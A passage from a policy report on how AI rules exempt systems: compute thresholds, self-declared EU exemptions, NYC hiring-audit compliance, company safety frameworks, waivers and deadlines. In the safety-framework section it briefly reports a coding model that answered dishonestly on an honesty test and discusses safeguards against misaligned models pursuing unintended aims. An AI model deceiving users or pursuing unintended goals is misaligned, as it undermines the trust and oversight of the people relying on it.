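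| Reuse with a 60% saving | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Reuse with a tenfold saving | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Expansion with a 20% saving | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion with a 76% saving | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| A hundredth of the training compute, with 100 to 1,000 times more inference | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Developers cannot avoid the state laws by fine-tuning, because those laws count the compute from both stages. The EU also counts both, since the AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Expansion is different because it reduces the number of operations the developer performs. If it saves more than a third in this example, the model stays below 10²⁶ even if a law counts every operation.

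The EU threshold covers five of the six cases, although Pistillo and Villalobos found that the Act does not address reuse. It covers them because it is low enough to leave a margin for efficient techniques. That margin would disappear for a model aimed at the threshold itself. A developer seeking the performance of a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could use any of the larger savings to stay below 10²⁵.

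### Evidence that firms gather below thresholds

Companies in other fields respond to size limits. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop, a pattern economists call bunching. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

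Some of the French firms may have misreported their size instead of limiting it. Researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris argued in 2022 that the bunching is much weaker in payroll records than in the staff numbers firms declare for tax. This matters for AI because regulators mostly depend on developers to calculate their own compute.

American audit rules are a closer comparison to Illinois. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires auditors to examine listed companies' internal controls, but regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that some companies stayed small to avoid this requirement, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

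No published study appears to have found bunching among AI developers. Bunching would be hard to detect because outside estimates of training compute can be too rough to show whether a model falls just above or just below a threshold. There are also few models to compare. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and none known above 10²⁶. CSIS counted three above 10²⁶ in 2026, far too few for the kind of analysis economists performed on French firms.

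A cluster of models just below 10²⁶ could simply reflect the cost of compute, which would lead developers to use distillation even if no threshold existed. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, relied on extra inference when no US law required testing at any compute level. Better evidence of avoidance would be a company's internal plans, or a training run that stopped just short of the threshold when further training was plainly worth the cost.

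Companies will probably bunch more just below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations than just below the revenue threshold of $500 million. A firm with sales of $499 million would have to turn away customers to avoid an audit, and the lost growth would soon exceed the auditor's fee. A developer may lose nothing by staying below a compute threshold if distillation produces an equally good model for less money.

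### When a fixed threshold covers too much

A threshold fixed in law can also cover models that no longer need special attention. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff might then spend most of its time on models well behind the frontier.

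Those models could still be dangerous. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026, because training methods improve. If the 2026 model could help someone build a weapon, so could the later one. The argument for exempting the later model is that it adds less danger when many similar models are already available and companies and governments have had time to prepare. That is reasonable for software flaws that companies have since repaired, but weaker for a dangerous pathogen with no vaccine.

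Better methods also cause the opposite error, by letting dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. After four years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴, below even the EU threshold. A single compute threshold cannot correct both errors, because raising it to keep up with cheaper chips would exempt more of the newly dangerous models, and lowering it would cover more of the harmless ones.

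New York's 2025 version partly adjusted for falling compute prices, because a model was covered only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. If the price of compute halved, a developer would need twice as many operations to reach the cost threshold. This would have limited the number of models covered without new legislation, but it would also have exempted more of the capable models, simply because they had become cheap to train.

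### Ways to correct the threshold

Legislators can let another body change the threshold or only recommend changes. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a type of regulation called a delegated act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes. New York's regulator can recommend updates in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois bill gave its emergency management agency a similar task from 2029. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the threshold itself from 2027.

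If California's department recommended a new definition in January 2027 and legislators passed it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible, but they favour compute and revenue over direct measures of capability. Ziosi and colleagues say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

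A second remedy is to adjust the compute threshold for known techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold ten times lower for reused models, which would be 10²⁵ operations under a law that sets it at 10²⁶, and 10²⁴ in the EU. For expanded models they suggest 5 × 10²⁵ or, more cautiously, 2 × 10²⁵. They consider this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2024. But they acknowledge that the number of organisations could grow quickly because reuse takes few enough resources that a team of six built one of their examples.

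A uniform tenfold adjustment would cover some models unnecessarily. If distillation reduces the compute needed by 60%, a distilled model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations performs like one trained from scratch with about 2.8 × 10²⁵. That is far below 10²⁶, but the model would still exceed the adjusted threshold of 10²⁵. The other proposal for reuse, which is more precise, would cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. This would close the gap that arises when a developer keeps the teacher private and releases the student. However, it would not cover a student whose teacher was just below the threshold, and a regulator would have to know which teacher the developer had used.

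Capability tests address the problem more directly because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how it was built. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model expected to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have included distilled and expanded models and would not have become outdated as training methods improved. The legislature replaced it with compute and cost thresholds. Developers would have struggled to predict a model's benchmark scores before training, and could have influenced the scores by choosing how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. Using capability tests to decide which models require testing is also circular, since someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A short screening test for every model above a low compute threshold would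 reduce that problem, at some cost to developers whose models turn out to be safe.

Designation lets an authority bring a particular model under the rules when a general threshold has missed it. The European Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest the classification. The state definitions give officials no similar power. Designation works well for an unusual model that has already attracted attention, but the authority needs information about models whose developers have no duty to report. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

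Lawmakers can also apply duties to companies instead of models. If a law covered every potentially dangerous model made by a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, the company could not avoid the law by distilling a frontier model into a smaller one. It would also know in advance that the law applied. Current state laws do not go that far, because a large developer's main duties cover only its models above 10²⁶ operations. A company threshold would still miss a small firm that distilled a rival's model or spent heavily on inference, so the law would also need a power to cover such cases by designation.

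## Exemptions that developers declare for themselves

Some exemptions depend on a company's own opinion rather than on something outsiders can at least estimate, such as a model's training compute. The company may decide, for example, that its software poses little risk or that its new model is no more dangerous than the last one, and officials may never review that decision.

### Low-risk systems in sensitive uses

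The EU AI Act normally treats AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Recital 53*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the exemption exists because some of these systems do not materially influence decisions or do little harm to the people concerned.

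The European Commission's *Article 6* sets four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The hiring tools in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | Hiring tool that would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Software that removes duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Software that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished report |
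| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Software that checks whether a hiring panel's finished decisions were unusually strict |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Software that translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of a police tool that estimates how much danger a possible victim of domestic violence faces.

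Suppose a company sells software that copies the dates, employers and qualifications from each CV into a standard form. A recruiter reads the forms and decides whom to interview, so the company can reasonably claim that the software performs a preparatory task. A year later the company adds a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well each applicant would do the job. The software now profiles applicants, which makes it high-risk even if recruiters can ignore the score.

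A version that hides every application without a driving licence would be harder to classify. The company could call this a narrow procedural task, because the software checks a single fact and predicts nothing. But if the software failed to recognise a foreign licence, the applicant would lose the chance at the job before any human saw the application. The company is the first to decide whether such a tool is exempt, and it avoids the cost of the high-risk duties if it decides that the tool is.

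Under Article 6(4), the company must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must show the document to national authorities on request. It does not need anyone's approval. Under Article 80, an authority that later disagrees can order the company to comply, and the company faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Yew and colleagues cite critics of letting providers apply this filter themselves, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has studied Article 6's effect on workplace AI, finds that the final text contains safeguards but leaves several problems. A broader objection is that the Act's product-safety approach does not address employers' power over workers. Article 6 will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

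### The dispute over registration

A provider that exempts its own system must also register it in an EU database. In late 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but an authority could have asked to see it only after learning about the system some other way.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament and the member states reinstated registration in their May 2026 agreement. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the adopted amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they also deleted points 7 and 9 from the list of information each entry must contain.

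Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original list, including the points that were removed. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt, or name the member states where they offer it. They must still give the system's name and purpose, its status on the market, and which of the four conditions they rely on. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that the maker of the CV software says it performs a preparatory task, but not why. An official in Portugal could not tell from the entry whether anyone offers the software there.

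Even the shorter entry gives outsiders something to check. If a company sells a hiring tool in the EU, the tool should be in the database, either as a high-risk system or as one that its provider considers exempt. If it is missing, the provider has probably broken the law, whether or not anyone has shown that the tool is dangerous. A false entry is also risky for the provider, because a competitor could report to the authorities that a tool registered as preparatory is advertised as ranking applicants.

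The entries could also help the Commission correct the exemption itself. Article 6(7) requires it to delete a condition when concrete and reliable evidence shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. If a large share of providers relied on the "narrow procedural task" condition, officials could request a sample of their assessments and check whether the claims were justified.

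A provider that thinks its product falls outside the listed uses altogether does not register it. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Under Article 49(4) of the original Act, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, those entries omit the condition the provider claims and its reasons. This secrecy may stop suspects from learning how a police tool works, but it also prevents people outside government from questioning the classification of systems that may affect someone's liberty.

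### Contesting a systemic-risk classification

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have to persuade the Commission to grant an exemption. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue in its notification to the Commission that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model keeps its classification and the safety duties that come with it.

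If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons.

The maker of a hiring tool needs no such consent. One reason for the difference is probably that few models exceed the compute threshold, while the listed uses cover a great many products in hiring, education and other fields. The Commission can examine a few arguments about very large models, but national authorities would struggle to approve every CV translation tool before it is sold.

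### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on how companies use a self-declared exemption comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

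The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gave a tool's score 60% of the weight would need an audit, but one that used the same tool and weighted its score equally with an interview would not. Each employer decides privately whether it needs an audit, and the law gives job applicants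 no formal way to challenge that decision.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, tested what an applicant could find out. It used a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers whether the search had missed anything.

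| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

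These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some used no hiring software, and others may have used it in ways the law does not cover. Employers could also have been waiting for an auditor, or have sent their notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs. The sample also favoured companies that hire graduates for professional jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

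A hypothetical example shows why counting published audits cannot solve the problem.

| Type of employer | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no hiring software | 60 | 40 |
| Uses software that the law does not cover | 25 | 25 |
| Uses covered software and illegally skips the audit | 10 | 30 |
| Publishes an audit | 5 | 5 |

In both cities, an outsider sees five audits and 95 employers that have published nothing. But the compliance rate among employers with a duty is 33% in City A (5 of 15) and 14% in City B (5 of 35). If employers that considered their software exempt had to file a short public notice, the outsider could separate them from the rest. Anyone could then show a violation by showing that an employer used hiring software but had filed neither an audit nor a notice.

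The published audits show signs of adverse selection. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, but in a companion study from 2024, people in the auditing industry told interviewers that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Another employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.80 for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why.

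An employer has a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The city's fines could reach about $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.70 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case. The high published ratios could also have other explanations, such as measurement errors or employers abandoning their worst tools.

The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply. Officials had trouble detecting such decisions. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His December 2025 announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, criticised how the city handled complaints and described how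 it struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. Better enforcement could therefore have found more cases even under the existing law. But these are only potential violations, and some of the employers might turn out to be lawfully exempt. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

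### Lighter testing under the EU Code of Practice

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can skip outside evaluation for a new model that they consider "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must not score materially higher on short tests of dangerous capabilities. The signatory must also foresee no new way for the model to cause serious harm and know of no design change that would increase the risk.

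This exception saves effort when a developer releases several minor versions a year, and it frees qualified evaluators to study larger changes. But a short test may miss a capability that a longer one would find. The developer also judges whether its own design changes matter, even though a full assessment could delay the release.

A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and cannot find qualified ones. Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a genuine search can fail. But a company can also make the search fail by offering too little time or access, or by insisting on terms that an independent evaluator would refuse. To tell the difference, regulators would need to see what the company offered as well as the result of the search.

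The Code requires a company that uses either exception to justify it in its report to the European AI Office. The Office therefore knows which models went without outside evaluation, whereas New York City receives no list of employers that consider themselves exempt. The public may know less than the Office, because the Code does not always require companies to publish these reports.

A 2026 dispute over Google's safety framework shows how hard it can be to decide whether earlier tests still apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it from the viewpoint of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such frameworks. Google's framework promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for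 Gemini 3 Pro.

Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that extra safety tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. A higher reasoning score is a good reason to repeat the tests and publish the results, even though it does not prove that a model is more dangerous.

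### Safety frameworks that companies interpret

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, and the developer is the first to interpret that framework. If it decides that one of its safeguards does not apply to a new model, it has in effect exempted the model from that safeguard. The clearest example is a dispute that began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

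OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

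OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation has a reasonable basis, since a misaligned model can presumably do less damage if it cannot work for long without human help. But if OpenAI cannot reliably measure this ability, it cannot be confident that the model lacks it. A more cautious company would apply the safeguards until it had a good test. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release. California's attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53, and a court would then decide what OpenAI had promised.

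Precise thresholds do not always prevent these disputes, because the developer can still decide which models they cover. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

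A company can also avoid disputes by promising less. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy that made further development conditional on safeguards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

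Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account suggests that strict duties can distort the assessments behind any exemption of this kind, because a company has more reason to conclude that a dangerous capability is absent when it would lose more by finding one.

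The policy analyst Dean Ball defends leaving the content of frameworks to companies, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for officials to write good technical standards. That argument supports letting a company choose its methods more than it supports letting the company decide, without outside review, whether it kept its promise. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to make that judgement, including whether a disputed reading such as OpenAI's counts as substantial compliance.

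## Waivers, deadlines and transitional exemptions

A company that wants a waiver must convince an official before it can ignore a rule. How much protection remains depends on what the company must prove, how many products one waiver covers and when it expires. Other exemptions depend on dates and need no approval. A system may be exempt from a new duty because its maker sold it before the law applied, or because the official who should have tested it missed the deadline.

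### Waivers for driverless cars

Some US vehicle safety standards require equipment, such as mirrors, that a driverless car does not need. A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption, but federal law requires it to establish one of four grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
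- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that protects people at least as well as the standard does.
- It would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- Without it, the manufacturer could not sell a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles.

A hardship exemption lasts up to three years and is open only to manufacturers that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. An exemption on any of the other three grounds lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. NHTSA must invite public comment before granting an exemption. It can attach conditions and renew an exemption that expires.

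In February 2020 Nuro became the first company to obtain such an exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small delivery pod with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. NHTSA excused it from rules on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras. Nuro could deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over two years but had to report on how they performed. General Motors applied in 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. It withdrew the application in 2024 without receiving a decision.

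Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, initially certified that its vehicle met the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted an exemption under a separate programme for research and demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicle complied with the standards.

The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year means that a mistaken approval puts a few thousand vehicles on the road at most. It also makes a driverless car hard to sell profitably, since a manufacturer cannot spread the cost of a factory over so few vehicles. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the cap to 25,000 at first and 100,000 later, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the cap was still 2,500 in 2025.

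### Waivers for small refineries

Under the US Renewable Fuel Standard, refiners must blend fuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel, or buy credits from companies that do. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt it if compliance would cause "disproportionate economic hardship". It can apply every year, and the law does not limit the number of exemptions or the amount of fuel they cover.

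The table gives EPA's original decisions. Each credit that a refinery no longer owed represents about one gallon of ethanol.

| Compliance year | Exemptions granted | Renewable fuel excused (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 8 | 210 |
| 2015 | 7 | 290 |
| 2016 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1,430 |

Between 2015 and 2017 the number of exemptions rose fivefold, and the volume they covered rose sixfold, to nearly a tenth of the national requirement. Congress had not changed the law, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had been too strict in requiring refineries to show that their survival was threatened, and a new administration was more willing to approve applications.

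In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a refinery could get an exemption even if it had gone without one in earlier years. EPA rejected more than 100 petitions in 2022, and courts overturned most of those refusals. In August 2025 the agency decided 175 petitions at once and granted 140 in full or in part.

Ethanol use probably fell by less than the excused volumes, because most American petrol would contain about 10% ethanol anyway.

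The test for exempting refineries is a poor model for AI because it is based on the applicant's finances rather than the danger, so a struggling developer with a hazardous model could easily pass. EPA can also make up for the exemptions it expects to grant by raising the percentage of renewable fuel that other refiners must blend, but regulators have no similar way to make up for exempting an AI model from testing.

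The vehicle rules fit better, but they would need changes. An official can compare a new braking system with an existing standard, but there is no accepted measure of how safe an ordinary frontier model is. Capping the number of products would also achieve little, since one model can serve millions of people. The rules would instead have to limit the number of users or what the model may do.

### Emergency waivers and sandboxes in the EU

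Before a company can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a specific system before the assessment is finished. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health, the environment or key infrastructure. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the article sets no maximum length.

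Article 46 waives the assessment procedure but not the safety requirements. The authority may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets those requirements, which is difficult to judge reliably before the assessment is complete. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified.

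Police and civil protection agencies can start using an unassessed system before it is authorised when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. For example, if a flood overwhelms an emergency call centre, the centre can use unassessed software to rank the calls and apply for authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the centre must stop immediately and discard the results. By then it may already have sent an ambulance to the wrong address.

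A regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, is a weaker form of relief. Under Article 57, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act. It remains liable for harm to other people, and it still has to meet the ordinary requirements when it takes the product to market. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce. Caroli reports that the AI Omnibus adds a sandbox at EU level.

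### The proposed US SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of federal regulations that obstruct an AI product. The office would pass each application to the agencies responsible for the rules.

An applicant would have to describe the product's benefits, such as lower prices or new jobs, and explain why they outweigh the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. It would also have to say how it planned to reduce those risks. This test is broader than equivalent safety, because a product could be more dangerous than its competitors and still qualify if officials valued its economic benefits highly enough.

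A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Each renewal would give officials a chance to end a waiver that has caused problems, but they might hesitate once customers depend on the product. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, but the committee had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

US federal law does not require testing of frontier models, so the bill would at first affect other rules, such as those in health care or transport. If Congress later created a testing duty and left the details to an agency, a developer might use the bill to seek a waiver from the agency's regulations.

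### The EU postponement and older systems

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus delayed the first group by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by twelve months, to August 2, 2028. Caroli explains that the technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how.

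That argument is based on incapacity, and it is reasonable for a short delay but less convincing as a solution to the Act's underlying problems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators merely postponed the problem instead of correcting it. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

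The delay also has a permanent effect because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Each month of postponement therefore adds to the number of exempt systems. If companies launched 50 new systems a month for the listed uses, sixteen extra months would exempt up to 800 more.

Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, and those in the EU's large border and migration databases by the end of 2030. General-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027. Article 111 sets no final date for older high-risk systems that only private companies use.

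The extension for transparency duties was much shorter. Caroli reports that new systems had to comply with the disclosure and watermarking rules from August 2026, while systems already on the market, such as older image generators, had four more months, until December 2.

### A system sold one day before the deadline

If a company sells the first copy of a job-applicant ranking tool on December 1, 2027, one day before the high-risk duties begin, the tool is exempt until its first significant design change. That change could come a week later or never.

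According to the Act's preamble, a "significant change" means much the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The following results apply this definition to the ranking tool.

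| What happens after December 2, 2027 | Does the exemption survive? |
|---|---|
| The company sells an identical copy to a new customer | Probably. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus said that one unit sold in time protects later units of the same type and model |
| It repairs a security flaw without affecting the rankings | Probably |
| It retrains the tool on recent applications, and the rankings change | Unclear. The new rankings could be less accurate or less fair |
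| It replaces the general-purpose model on which the tool runs | Unclear, but a new model could alter nearly every result |
| It extends the tool to decide which employees to dismiss | Probably not, because the purpose has changed |

The retraining case is difficult because the definition depends on an earlier assessment. An exempt tool never had one, so there is no list of planned changes and no record of how well the tool met the requirements before. To show that retraining had affected compliance, an official would first have to reconstruct how the old version behaved.

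Small updates can also add up, as they can in models that companies use internally. An authority that compared only consecutive versions might never find a significant change. It would need to compare the current version with the one from December 1, 2027, which it could do only if the company had kept a copy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925, would require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already in use would need no report until it changed substantially. But large developers would also have to write and follow a safety framework covering all their frontier models, including old ones. An independent auditor would check each year whether they had followed it.

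The bill's examples of a substantial modification include releasing a model's weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. Such a change counts only if it makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary, which leaves room for the same kind of argument. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to set more precise criteria.

### Evidence from older power plants

American air-pollution law has exempted existing installations for more than fifty years. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict emission limits for new power plants but excused existing ones unless their owners made major modifications. An old coal plant could therefore be cheaper to run than a cleaner replacement, which gave its owner a reason to keep it open.

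Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied private electricity companies from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years, but they did not find a statistically significant effect on sulphur dioxide emissions. The evidence that exemptions keep old equipment in use longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased pollution in this period.

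In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners of exempt coal plants invested less in them when the government enforced the condition about modifications more strictly, apparently because they feared they would lose the exemption if they upgraded. The study found no discernible effect on emissions.

A hiring tool could produce a similar result. If its maker finds that the tool rejects too many older applicants, fixing this may require a new design, which would end the exemption. To keep the exemption, the maker might leave the fault alone or patch it superficially. Competition limits how long most exempt systems will last, because software becomes outdated much faster than a power plant and customers may switch to a better product. The problem is likely to be worse for tools built deep into an employer's personnel system, because they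 are expensive to replace.

### Release when the evaluator misses a deadline

The exemptions described so far depend on the company's product or circumstances, but a developer can also avoid a test because the evaluator is late. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law dated June 2, contains such a rule. Later that month, Khan (2026) examined the proposal provision by provision in a commentary with the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology.

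OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already runs voluntary tests of models, to evaluate the most capable models before release. This requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The developer could then release a model "without penalty" if CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing the evaluation, whether from a shortage of people or hardware or for another reason. OpenAI does not suggest how long CAISI should have.

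CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, even if it finished its evaluation on time. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. A missed deadline would deprive the public of that information and remove the chance that a bad finding might persuade the developer to wait. OpenAI separately proposes that federal agencies should not use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. If a model released after a missed deadline counted as unevaluated, its developer would still have a commercial reason to let CAISI finish.

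Khan objects that the rule lets more models go on sale without an evaluation when CAISI is busy. If CAISI can complete four evaluations within the legal period and developers submit ten models, six can go on sale unevaluated. CAISI could limit the damage by starting with the most dangerous models, if it can identify them in advance. But a developer that expected a bad result could submit its model when the queue was longest, or respond slowly to requests for access.

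The case for a deadline is that an official should not be able to block a product indefinitely by doing nothing. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but proposes either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension works for a temporary rush but not for a permanent shortage, because an evaluator that receives ten models per period and completes four adds six to its backlog every period. Khan also contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests.

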